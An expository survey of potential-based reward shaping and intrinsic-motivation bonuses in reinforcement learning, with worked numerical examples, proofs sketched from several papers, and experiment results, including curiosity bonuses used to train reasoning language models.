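A *BAMDP potential-based shaping function*, or *BAMPF*, starts with a potential φ(h) for every history h. After each step, the agent receives the discounted potential of its new history minus the potential of the old one:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

For example, φ can be the number of different cells that the maze robot has visited since training began. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot has visited four cells. Entering a fifth cell earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, while moving to a familiar cell earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. Once the robot has visited ten cells, entering a new cell earns −0.1 and moving to a familiar one earns −1, so the new cell is still better by 0.9.

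A designer can rewrite almost any bonus in this form by using the quantity it rewards as the potential. The agent then gains reward when the quantity rises and loses that reward when the quantity falls.

### When the potentials cancel

As in classical shaping, the discounted bonuses form a telescoping sum. After T steps of training, only two terms remain:

γᵀφ(h_T) − φ(h₀)

The second term is the same for every learning algorithm because they all start with the same history. The first term depends on what the algorithm has done, so the proof works only if this term vanishes. For potentials over positions, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) states when it does: the task must never end, the discount factor must be below 1, and the potential must be bounded.

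Lidayan and colleagues do not include boundedness in their definition, and for histories it is essential. An agent can reach the same position in many ways, but each history has only one predecessor. A designer can therefore take any bonus F, however harmful, and calculate a potential for it one step at a time:

φ(hₜ) = (φ(hₜ₋₁) + F(hₜ)) / γ

Suppose a television gives the robot a bonus of 1 at every step, for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential starts at 0, rises to 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72 over the next three steps, and reaches about 1,930 after 50 steps. The bonus now has the required form, but the potentials don't cancel it, because γᵀφ(h_T) approaches 10, the total discounted bonus from watching for ever.

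If the potential is bounded, γᵀφ(h_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping changes every learning algorithm's expected return by the same amount, −φ(h₀). The differences between algorithms therefore stay the same, and the Bayes-optimal algorithm remains the best. The number of cells visited is a bounded potential because the maze has a limited number of cells.

An algorithm that plans only k steps ahead cannot rely on the last term vanishing. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm maximises the shaped return over those steps, its regret is at most

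2γᵏ · (φ_max + R_max · γ/(1 − γ))

Here φ_max and R_max are the largest possible sizes of the potential and the extrinsic reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a maze of 100 cells and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 218 × 0.9ᵏ. For k = 50 steps, it is about 1.1, which is more than the exit reward, so it guarantees nothing. For 100 steps, it is below 0.006.

### A counterexample for other bonuses

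Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that a bonus must have this form to be safe in every learning problem. The count bonus, 1/√N, shows why. Suppose the maze robot can enter a dead end directly, for an extrinsic reward of 0.25, or pass through one other new cell first and get no extrinsic reward. Either way, it then stays in the dead end, and every step counts as another visit.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits to the dead end earn bonuses worth about 4.47. Going there directly is worth 4.72 in total, while the detour is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.47, or about 5.02. The robot therefore takes the detour and misses the extrinsic reward.

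The general proof follows the classical one and builds a similar problem for any bonus without the required form. In each problem, two routes lead to the same dead end. If one route earns a total bonus larger by Δ, the other gets an extrinsic reward larger by Δ/2, which is too little to outweigh the difference in bonus. In the example, Δ is about 0.55.

Lidayan and colleagues overlook an exception in their proof. A bonus can depend on extrinsic rewards, since they are part of the history. A bonus equal to the extrinsic reward doubles every return, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged in any problem, but no bounded potential can produce it. Ng and colleagues had allowed for such rescaling in their 1999 theorem. Lidayan and colleagues' proof calculates the later bonuses as if the step into the dead end had earned no extrinsic reward, so it works only for bonuses that don't depend on extrinsic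 rewards, such as those based on visit counts, prediction errors or policy entropy.

For potentials over positions, Jenner and colleagues show that knowing which moves are impossible usually does not give a designer more freedom in choosing a bonus. If different actions could lead the agent to two different next states, potential-based shaping is still the only bonus sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged, whatever the remaining facts about the environment turn out to be.

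### Two slot machines and ten pulls

The theorem is about the best learning algorithm, so it applies directly to *meta-learning*, in which one program, the meta-learner, trains another to learn well. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on their game of ten pulls on two slot machines, which pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The learner was a neural network with a memory. Its inputs at each step were the last machine it had pulled, whether that machine had paid out, and the number of pulls left. Each new game began with the machines in random order.

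Each pull of the worse machine earns 0.8 less on average than a pull of the better one, so a learner that chooses at random has a regret of 4 per game. The best strategy is to pull whichever machine is more likely to be the better one, which gives a regret of about 0.62.

Without shaping, the meta-learner was slow to stop its learners from switching machines too often. Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to the number of pulls of the first machine to pay out. They set it to zero at the end of the episode, after the tenth pull, following Grześ's rule. Only the meta-learner received the pseudo-rewards.

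The discount factor was 0.8. In a shortened game of three pulls, suppose the first machine pays out at once and the learner stays with it. The bonuses are 0.8, then 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, and finally −2 because the potential drops to zero. Their discounted sum is

0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.8² × 2 = 0

The bonuses sum to zero whatever the learner does. Except on the last pull, though, staying with the winning arm earns a bonus 0.8 higher at that step than switching does. This gives the meta-learner early feedback without changing the total reward.

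Lidayan and colleagues trained each version ten times. With the BAMPF, regret fell faster, and the meta-learner still converged on an optimal strategy. When they used the same count directly as a reward, the meta-learner settled on a learner that stuck too long with the first option that won, and regret never fell to the optimal level.

The harm came from games in which the worse machine happened to pay out first. Pulling that machine again raised the count by 1 for that step and every later one, while pulling the better machine would have earned only 0.8 more in extrinsic reward. The learner could therefore maximise the shaped return by pulling the worse machine until the game ended, however often it failed to pay.

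### Why ordinary learners need more

Most designers train one agent on one task and care about its final policy, but the theorem for meta-learning concerns the return over all of training. As Bahrpeyma points out, a bonus that preserves the best behaviour in a problem that includes the learner's knowledge may not preserve the best policy in the original task.

An ordinary learner looks for the policy with the highest return in a single episode. If an episode starts after history hₜ and lasts N steps, its shaped return is

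G − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ)

where G is the extrinsic return. The policy can affect the last term. With a potential over positions, the designer sets this term to zero. Doing the same with a potential that measures knowledge would treat the agent as if it forgot everything at the end of the episode, although it will use what it has learned in the next one.

Suppose the potential is the agent's latest prediction error, which is 10 in front of a noisy television and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.95 and episodes of eight steps, a policy that ends the episode at the television earns 0.95⁸ × 10, or about 6.6, more than one that ends it elsewhere, and this advantage never fades. In meta-learning the same potential would be safe, because the sum of bonuses continues after the episode ends.

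For ordinary learners, Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that is bounded and never falls during training. They then prove that for any tolerance ε, however small, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the shaped return earns an extrinsic return within ε of the best possible. The proof has three steps:

1. A quantity that never falls and has an upper limit must level off. From some point on, all its remaining increases together come to less than ε.
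2. In any later episode, compare the shaped returns of two policies. Both start from the same history, so the starting potential cancels. The bonuses can then favour one policy only through the difference between the final potentials, multiplied by γᴺ.
3. The policy that the learner follows ends with a potential less than ε above the starting one. Any other policy ends with at least the starting potential, because the potential never falls. The bonuses can therefore make up for a loss of less than ε in extrinsic return.

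In the maze, the number of visited cells stops rising once the robot has entered its last new cell. After that, the bonus gives no policy an advantage, as long as all episodes have the same length.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the potential can rise from 0 to at most 100, it can increase by 0.1 or more in at most 1,000 episodes, but those episodes may come at any time, even after a million steps without change. A flat curve therefore does not show that the bonus has lost its influence.

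The third step also assumes that the learner follows the policy that maximises the shaped return. Suppose the robot always avoids one side room. The number of visited cells levels off, but a policy that visits the room might still have a higher shaped return than one that goes straight to the exit. If the learner found that policy and followed it, the count would rise and the policy's advantage would disappear. The theorem rules out a learner that keeps maximising the shaped return while doing worse at the task, but it does not ensure that the learner finds a good policy.

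The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. If the potential has settled at 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, every further step gives the agent a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. An agent that ends the episode after two steps instead of ten avoids eight of these penalties, which raises its discounted return by about 2.3. If it can end the episode by jumping off a cliff, this gain could be enough to make it jump, and the gain would not fade with training.

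The designer corrects this by adding the missing penalties to the last step of a shorter episode, as if the agent had waited until the time limit without learning anything. Lidayan and colleagues do this by multiplying the final potential by the discount factor once for each remaining step. In the example, both episodes then end with a term of 0.9¹⁰ × 5, so the shorter one no longer has an advantage.

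In Bahrpeyma's classification, the guarantee for meta-learning is exact, while the one for ordinary learners is only approximate and takes effect eventually. Bahrpeyma's review confirms neither guarantee for learners that use deep neural networks. One practical difficulty is that many of these learners store past steps and train on them again later. If a designer updates the potential of the state after a stored step but keeps the old value for the state before it, the two values come from different versions of the potential and don't cancel in the sum. Updating both values gives valid potential-based rewards in each round of training, but the learner's target then changes from round to round.

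### A hundred levers

Lidayan and colleagues tested a bounded potential on a task with a single state and 100 levers. One lever gave a reward of 10 at every pull, and the others gave nothing. The agent was a DQN whose choices were all random for the first 20 steps, after which the share of random choices fell gradually to 5% by step 120. It would make about 72 random pulls in those 120 steps, with a roughly even chance of trying the rewarding lever.

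The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. In 32 runs, agents with this BAMPF tried more levers on average than agents without a bonus, and they still learned to pull the right lever at every step.

For comparison, other agents received an entropy bonus, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. These agents kept switching between the right lever and others. If entropy uses natural logarithms, the rewards per step are as follows:

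| Behaviour | Extrinsic reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right lever | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right lever every second pull, different levers in between | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Ten different levers in turn, including the right one | 1 | 23 | 24 |

The agent can keep earning the entropy bonus for ever, but it can try a lever for the first time only once. The weight of 10 was also very high. With a weight of 3, the last row would total only about 7.9, and always pulling the right lever would be best. The experiment therefore shows that a designer has to get the weight of an entropy bonus right, which is not necessary with the BAMPF. It doesn't show that entropy bonuses generally cause switching.

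It is less clear why the BAMPF helped. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has tried 50 levers loses 5 every time it pulls a familiar one and gets no reward. Its estimates for familiar levers fall, while those for untried levers may stay near their starting values, so the untried levers look better. A constant penalty on every pull might have had much the same effect, but Lidayan and colleagues did not test one.

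There is good evidence that such constants matter. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learner to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal value of each cell as the potential. Every optimal step then earns zero, and every mistake earns less than zero. The learner learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0 or all 0.01, but did not learn the task within 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1.

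The reason lies in the first update. When the learner tries an action for the first time, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than

(1 − γ) · Q_init

where Q_init is the initial estimate. With initial estimates of −1, a small mistake can meet this condition, so the learner repeats it, like the robot that kept walking into the wall. With initial estimates of 1, not even an optimal step meets it. Instead of changing the initial estimates, the designer can add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts the reward for every step that does not end the episode. The best policy stays the same, but the learner may find it much sooner or much later.

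### Three rewards for climbing a hill

Lidayan and colleagues' largest test used *Mountain Car*, in which a car must drive out of a valley. The agent received a reward of −1 at every step, and an episode ended when the car reached the goal or after 200 steps. The researchers trained the agents with PPO and compared three pseudo-rewards based on the car's *displacement*, its horizontal distance from the lowest point of the valley. They ran each version ten times.

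The first version added a bonus of four times the car's displacement at every step. This helped the agent get further uphill early in training, but it then learned to avoid the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent gains reward overall whenever its displacement is above 0.25. It can keep gaining reward by staying high on the slopes, and reaching the goal would end this. Lidayan and colleagues note that a different weight on displacement might have left the best policy unchanged.

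**Displacement as a classical potential.** The second version used ten times the current displacement as the potential. It did no harm, but the agent learned no better than without a bonus. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car soon has to roll back down, losing the reward it gained on the way up. When the potential is positive, the bonus can even be negative while the car is still climbing. With their discount factor of 0.99, a car at a displacement of 0.5 has to gain more than about 0.005 in the next step to get a positive bonus, and it gains less than that as it slows down near its highest point.

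**Largest displacement so far.** The third version used the greatest displacement the car had reached in training. This potential never falls, and it is bounded because the track has a limited width. The agent does not lose it by rolling back, which it has to do to gain speed. Since the car sometimes got further than usual by luck, the researchers smoothed the record:

Mₜ = 0.5 · max(Mₜ₋₁, current displacement) + 0.5 · Mₜ₋₁

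Suppose the record M is 0.2 and the car reaches 0.4. M rises to 0.3 and stays there even if the car rolls back. When the car next reaches 0.4, M rises to 0.35, so the agent still earns something for repeating what it first did by chance. With ten times M as the potential, and with the correction for episodes that ended early, the agent explored further uphill sooner than it did without a bonus. It also learned to reach the goal sooner, and did not learn to avoid the goal.

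Lidayan and colleagues conclude that displacement is a poor guide to the value of opportunity (VOO) in this task, and that the record is a better guide to the value of information (VOI). But a potential over positions and speeds, rather than histories, can also work here. Müller and Kudenko trained a DQN on *Mountain Car* with a potential based on the car's speed. The agent did not solve the task reliably without shaping, but it did with the potential for two of the constants they tried. The better constant added 1 to the reward for every step before the last, which cancelled the task's penalty of 1. The displacement potential may therefore have failed because of the quantity it used, the constant or both.

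### Repairing Curiosity

Lidayan and colleagues write that bonuses for the total information gathered so far, such as visit counts and information gain, naturally belong to the class of bounded potentials that never decrease. However, both need some adjustment to meet the conditions. The sum of 1/√N over all visits grows without limit, so a designer has to use a different measure, such as the number of different states visited.

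The natural potential for information gain is the agent's certainty, which can fall. If the robot is 90% sure that a door is open and then finds evidence that makes it only 50% sure, its uncertainty rises from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The designer could instead use the greatest certainty the agent has reached so far, which never falls.

The curiosity bonus needs a larger change because prediction error constantly rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues replace the error with two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for a better model of how the environment works.

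The first potential depends only on the current state. It is the error that a fixed model f̂ makes when it predicts fixed features f of that state:

φ(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

This resembles random network distillation, except that the model doesn't learn during an episode. The potential therefore depends only on the agent's position, and the classical theorem applies. Even if the error is highest at the television, the agent cannot gain by staying there.

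The second potential measures how much the forward model has improved since training began. The designer chooses a fixed set of transitions, calculates the model's average error on them at the start and again now, and takes the difference as the model's *accuracy*. The potential is the best accuracy so far, smoothed in the same way as the record in *Mountain Car*:

φ̄(hₜ₊₁) = 0.5 · φ̄(hₜ) + 0.5 · max(φ̄(hₜ), accuracy)

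If the set includes transitions at the television, the model may occasionally predict them slightly better, but it cannot keep improving at predicting random pictures. So the agent can earn only a limited amount of reward from watching.

In the eight-state model, Lidayan and colleagues chose the fixed errors by hand. The potential was 0 in S0, 1 in S1 to S3, and 3 in S4 to S7. With the discount factor of 0.95, this part of the bonus pays:

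- from S0 to S1: 0.95
- watching television in S1 or S2: −0.05
- from S3 to S4: 1.85
- from S4 back to S3: −2.05

With plain Curiosity at a weight of η = 4, watching television had given an average reward of 1 per step. Now it gives a slightly negative reward, and the step from S3 towards the goal gives a large positive one. For the second potential, the researchers used a set of transitions from S1 to S5, several of them at the television, and multiplied the accuracy by 5.

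Over 20 runs, the Q-learner with both parts found the reward at S7 sooner than the same learner without pseudo-rewards, and kept collecting it. Each part also helped on its own. Long before the learner received any extrinsic reward, it assigned a higher value to moving right from S3 than to moving left.

This is a favourable test, because the hand-chosen errors were larger near the reward. They were meant to represent a model that is most accurate near the start, but in this corridor they also guide the agent towards the goal. In a maze where the unfamiliar rooms lay away from the exit, the same kind of potential would at first lead the agent away from the exit too, although it could not make staying away the best policy.

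Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to convert a bonus by hand. The designer has to find a quantity with an upper limit, make sure it never falls, and choose a scale large enough to affect the agent's behaviour. For Curiosity, the designer also has to choose the fixed model and the transitions for measuring accuracy.

In larger environments, these choices go out of date as the agent explores. Lidayan and colleagues suggest updating the fixed model and the transitions every few training batches, but never during an episode. Each new set of transitions gives the agent something new to earn, so each set must stay fixed long enough for the second potential to level off, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes. Their own tests did not need these updates. The largest used a car described by two numbers, its position and speed, so it remains to be shown that the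 repaired bonus works for agents that learn from images, the kind Pathak and colleagues designed Curiosity for.

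## How else can an existing bonus be corrected or limited?

Lidayan and colleagues had to choose the potentials for their repaired Curiosity bonus by hand. Other researchers have looked for automatic conversions that can be applied to almost any bonus. Still others keep the bonus's form but limit its size.

### Potentials that change over time

The first step was to let the potential depend on time as well as position. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* recounts, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged:

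γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent is in state s at time t and reaches s′ at time t′. The potentials cancel as in the classical case if each bonus subtracts the potential that the state the agent is leaving had when the agent entered it. Suppose the maze robot enters the near cell when the cell's potential is −1, and the designer lowers that potential to −3 before the robot leaves. The next bonus must still subtract −1. If it subtracts −3 instead, the robot gains an extra 2 that nothing cancels.

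Devlin and Kudenko also proved that these bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria of tasks with several agents, meaning the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold when the potential changes, so a designer can't replace the potential by setting the learner's initial estimates.

This covers potentials that the designer revises during training, but a curiosity bonus isn't defined as a difference of potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to automatically convert any reward that depends on a single transition into this form. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion protects only the first action of an episode, and that later actions may be suboptimal for the real task.

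### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert a bonus without asking the designer for a potential. Their method, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* or PBIM, gives the agent the ordinary bonus at every step except the last. On the last step, it takes everything back. If an episode has N steps and F₀, F₁ and so on are the bonuses, the agent receives on the last step

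−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Each bonus is divided by a power of the discount factor because the agent repays it later, when rewards count for less.

Suppose the maze robot earns 1 and then 0.5 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.9. On the third step it receives

−(1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9) ≈ −1.79

The discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 1.79 = 0. If the robot had found a more novel cell on the second step and received a bonus of 1 there, the last bonus would have been −2.35, and the total would still have been zero.

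The robot also can't gain by changing course halfway. After the first step, its remaining bonuses and deductions add up to −1/0.9, or about −1.11, whatever it does next. The method requires each bonus to depend only on what has happened so far. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment usually doesn't, because it depends on actions the agent could take later.

Even though the total is always zero, the bonus can help because the agent learns about it long before learning about the deduction that cancels it. Forbes and colleagues consider this delay an advantage, since the agent follows the bonus early in training and disregards it later.

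Subtracting the earlier bonuses at the end of an episode can mislead the agent while it is still learning. Novelty bonuses are positive, so the subtraction puts a large penalty on the last step, which is often the one that reaches the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the adjusted bonuses average about zero throughout the episode, including at the end.

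### Choosing when to take it back

*Generalized Reward Matching*, or GRM, lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) · Fᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

The sum runs over all steps i up to the present one, and m(t, i) is the share of bonus i subtracted at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no part of a bonus can be subtracted before the agent receives it. PBIM is the case in which each bonus is subtracted in full at the last step.

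With a delay of one step, the robot in the example receives 1, then 0.5 − 1/0.9 = −0.61, and finally −0.5/0.9 = −0.56, so the discounted total is again zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* proves that every potential-based reward that meets its condition for preserving the best policies can also be written in this form.

The researchers tested these conversions on the small MiniGrid map with the key and the locked door. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to a cell in the current episode. Without conversion, such a bonus can make an agent delay reaching the goal. With α = 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995, a second visit to the same cell earns 0.0125, while waiting one step reduces the goal reward by at most a fraction of 0.005. With α = 0.005 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second visit earns only 0.0025, which is less than the loss of about 0.01 from waiting near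 the goal.

The table gives the average number of steps that trained agents took per episode. Episodes stopped after 640 steps.

| Bonus | Steps, weak bonus (α = 0.005) | Steps, strong bonus (α = 0.025) | Training steps needed with the strong bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | never learned |
| Unconverted | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 | never learned |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
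| GRM, delay of 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, delay of 10, average subtracted | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, delay of 1, average subtracted | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

In the third column, the agent needed the bonus to learn the task, but the bonus also led it to learn a slow route. Subtracting each bonus ten steps later kept the benefit and removed most of the harm. Plain PBIM, which has the same guarantee, prevented the agent from learning at all. The reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between separately trained agents.

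The second test, *Cliff Walking*, checked whether the conversions could neutralise a useless bonus. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away, losing 1 per ordinary step and 100 for falling, and gaining 100 at the goal. A Q-learner without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes. A Q-learner with a random network distillation bonus, multiplied by 1,000, took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Agents using the conversions that subtracted the average learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus.

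In Forbes and colleagues' original version of this test, neither the agents with the unconverted bonus nor those with plain PBIM ever reached the goal. Subtracting the average mattered in both papers, but their results differ on how much harm the unconverted bonus does.

A bonus could be useful on a longer cliff, because the goal was 52 steps away. In the original study, no agent learned a reliable route, though agents using PBIM with the average subtracted earned more than agents without a bonus. In the later study, agents without a bonus did as well as those with the best conversions, so the conversions again mainly prevented harm. A ten-step delay without subtraction, which had worked so well with the key, produced some of the worst routes on the short cliff. Designers therefore still have to choose the delay by trial and error.

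### Does information lose its value when an episode ends?

Lidayan and colleagues object that these conversions treat information as worthless after the episode ends. Suppose a side room in the maze contains a map showing a shortcut. Looking at the map takes the robot two moves, which lowers its return in this episode from 0.39 to 0.31 but raises its return in every later episode. PBIM cancels the robot's bonus for entering the room before the episode is over, so a robot that anticipates this has no reason to enter.

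The objection is correct but doesn't affect the theorem, because the two approaches protect different things. PBIM and GRM protect the best policy within a single episode by giving every policy the same total bonus from the first episode on, even if the underlying bonus has no upper limit and never fades. BAMPFs protect the best way of learning across all episodes, so the robot can keep its reward for finding the map. For ordinary learners, BAMPFs protect the final policy only after the potential has levelled off.

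PBIM thus poses a problem for a designer who wants a curious agent, because the bonus encourages exploration only while the agent fails to foresee that the bonus will be taken back. In the easier version of the key task, the agent took 1.67 million steps to learn using PBIM with the average subtracted, compared with 1.46 million using the unconverted bonus. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to ignore the bonus before it had finished learning the task.

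### Correcting only the bonuses that change a decision

The conversions also fail in long episodes. The agents in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* played *Montezuma's Revenge* for up to 4,500 steps per episode, with a random network distillation bonus discounted at 0.99 per step. At that discount factor, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of more than 10¹⁹ at the end of a 4,500-step episode, compared with about 620 after 640 steps, the maximum in the key task.

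With PBIM, the agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. The researchers ran each PBIM version only once, but they found penalties of the expected size in both runs. GRM did best with the shortest delay, but even then scored significantly below the unconverted bonus.

The researchers also question whether the total bonus must be the same for all actions. For example, neither PBIM nor GRM can reproduce a bonus equal to the extrinsic reward, although such a bonus is harmless. The researchers' alternative, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if that bonus would reverse a decision.

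The agent keeps separate estimates of its extrinsic and intrinsic returns. V_E and V_I are the returns it expects from its present state if it continues with its current policy. Q_E is the extrinsic return it expects if it first takes a particular action. F is the bonus for that action, and V_I(s′) is the intrinsic return it expects afterwards. The action's shortfall compared with the current policy is

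Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

There are two rules:

- If the action is worse than the current policy for the real task (Q_E < V_E), its combined value must be lower too. If it isn't, ADOPS reduces the bonus until it is.
- If the action is at least as good for the real task, its combined value must be at least as high. If it falls short, ADOPS increases the bonus by Ω.

Suppose the robot expects an extrinsic return of 0.5 and an intrinsic return of 0.2, for a total of 0.7. Turning back to an unexplored corridor would lower its extrinsic return to 0.4 but bring a bonus of 0.5 now and another 0.1 later, for a total of 1.0. Because this exceeds 0.7, ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 0.5 to just under 0.2. If the immediate bonus had been 0.1, the total would have been 0.6, and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged.

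Before the agent has found any reward, both extrinsic estimates are about zero, so the second rule applies to every action. Actions that are especially novel keep their advantage, so the agent can still explore. Later, the correction can block exploration. The certainty-equivalent caterpillar values staying on the weed at 420 and any trip to the bush at less than that, so ADOPS would cancel every bonus large enough to send it there. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent that still has to explore doesn't have. It also assumes that training never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

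The researchers therefore tested a second version, ADOPES, which starts with no correction and increases it to full strength during training. They trained most methods 20 times. ADOPS and ADOPES both scored significantly higher than the earlier conversions, but only ADOPES scored significantly higher than the unconverted bonus (p = 0.038). The last result is weak evidence because they tested three versions of their method.

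The third version was ADOPES with half the usual bonus, and it learned fastest. This suggests that the standard bonus was too large. The comparison did not include an uncorrected bonus at half strength, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from halving the bonus without ADOPES.

### Reducing the weight

A designer can also reduce the weight on the bonus until the unwanted behaviour disappears. This is simple, but a weight that is safe in one task may be too small to help in another.

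*Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping*, which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022, lowers the bonus's weight in equal steps until it reaches zero. After that, the agent trains on the extrinsic reward alone, so the bonus can't affect which policy is best. In the experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the weight reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They apparently needed the bonus to keep finding the game's rare rewards.

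In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues present an algorithm that increases the bonus's weight when exploration seems to help and reduces it when exploration seems unnecessary. It treats the extrinsic reward as a constraint, so the agent may pursue the combined reward as long as its extrinsic return doesn't fall below what it could earn by pursuing the extrinsic reward alone. The algorithm saves the designer from tuning the weight by hand, but it requires additional networks and training steps. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, it doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

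### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Designers have begun using the same bonuses to train language models to reason. The model writes a solution to a problem, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few familiar lines of reasoning.

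Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried a count bonus. They converted each solution into a short code and counted how often each code occurred. Most solutions got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts could hardly distinguish them. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here o₁ to o_T are the *tokens* (words or parts of words) that make up the solution, and π is the probability the model gave each one, given the problem and the tokens before it. B is about 0.1 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave every token a probability of 0.1.

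A solution can be surprising because it is nonsense. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward r:

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω and α are 1, and κ is 2. Without the limit, a familiar right answer with B = 0.1 would earn 1.1 and a bizarre wrong one with B = 2.3 would earn 1.3, so training would favour the wrong one. With the limit, the wrong answer would earn −0.5.

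Among wrong answers, the bonus is still smaller for those the model was confident in, so their total reward is lower. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it stayed more confident in the right ones.

Dai and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. They compared several ways of reducing the weight ω during training.

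| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

The constant bonus gave no improvement on average, and the model's choices kept fluctuating. Like Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, the best schedule eventually removes the bonus. Here, removing it did not make performance collapse, perhaps because the model already solved many of the problems and so kept receiving rewards.

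They also tried a bonus for PPO, which trains a separate network to predict the reward. They gave this network several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and gave the model a bonus where the predictions disagreed. They capped this bonus in the same way. Average accuracy stayed at 46.5% with two outputs and rose to between 48% and 49% with four or more.

### Filtering what the bonus rewards

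*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a count bonus work for text. Each time the model produces a token, a second network receives the context up to that point and learns to predict the results of 20 new coin flips, written as 1 and −1. Because the flips are random, its best prediction is the average of the flips it has seen for similar contexts. After one visit, the squares of these averages are all 1. After 100 visits, the averages are close to zero and their squares average about 1/100. The method can therefore estimate 1/N, where N is the number of visits, from the size of the network's output without counting visits.

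This bonus initially rewarded the wrong kind of novelty. Some of the highest values went to Python code, which the model sometimes wrote even though it couldn't run it. A model could also have earned the bonus by repeating itself or producing rare characters. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the 30% of tokens with the highest values in each solution, discard isolated tokens, and remove code and other irrelevant material.

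They then ignore the remaining bonus if it is below the average for solutions to the same problem. Finally, they cap its effect on the *advantage*, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces a solution. With their settings, the bonus can raise an advantage of 1 to at most 1.5, and one of −1 to at most −0.5.

The next table shows how the filters affected a model with seven billion parameters. Each figure is the share of problems the model solved at least once in a fixed number of attempts, from 8 to 256, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

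| Training | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 65.2% |
| Bonus with all filters | 67.4% |
| Without the filters for high and adjacent values | 65.6% |
| Without the filter for irrelevant material | 63.8% |

Zhang and colleagues give 65.8% for training without a bonus, but their six scores average 65.2%. Compared with that average, the bonus without the first two filters had almost no effect, although the 65.8% figure makes it look slightly harmful. Without the filter for irrelevant material, the model did worse than with no bonus, much as agents in mazes did with the noisy television.

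The differences are small. One of the six sets is a competition paper with 30 problems, and the model solved 18 of them with the full bonus and 15 without it. The three extra problems account for 1.7 of the 2.2 points gained.

In a second task, the model wrote queries for databases unlike those it had trained on. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 94.6% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. This fell to 82.9% after training without the bonus and to 85.6% after training with it. The bonus recovered only a small part of the variety that training had removed, but it raised the success rate on a single attempt from 74.7% to 78.0%.

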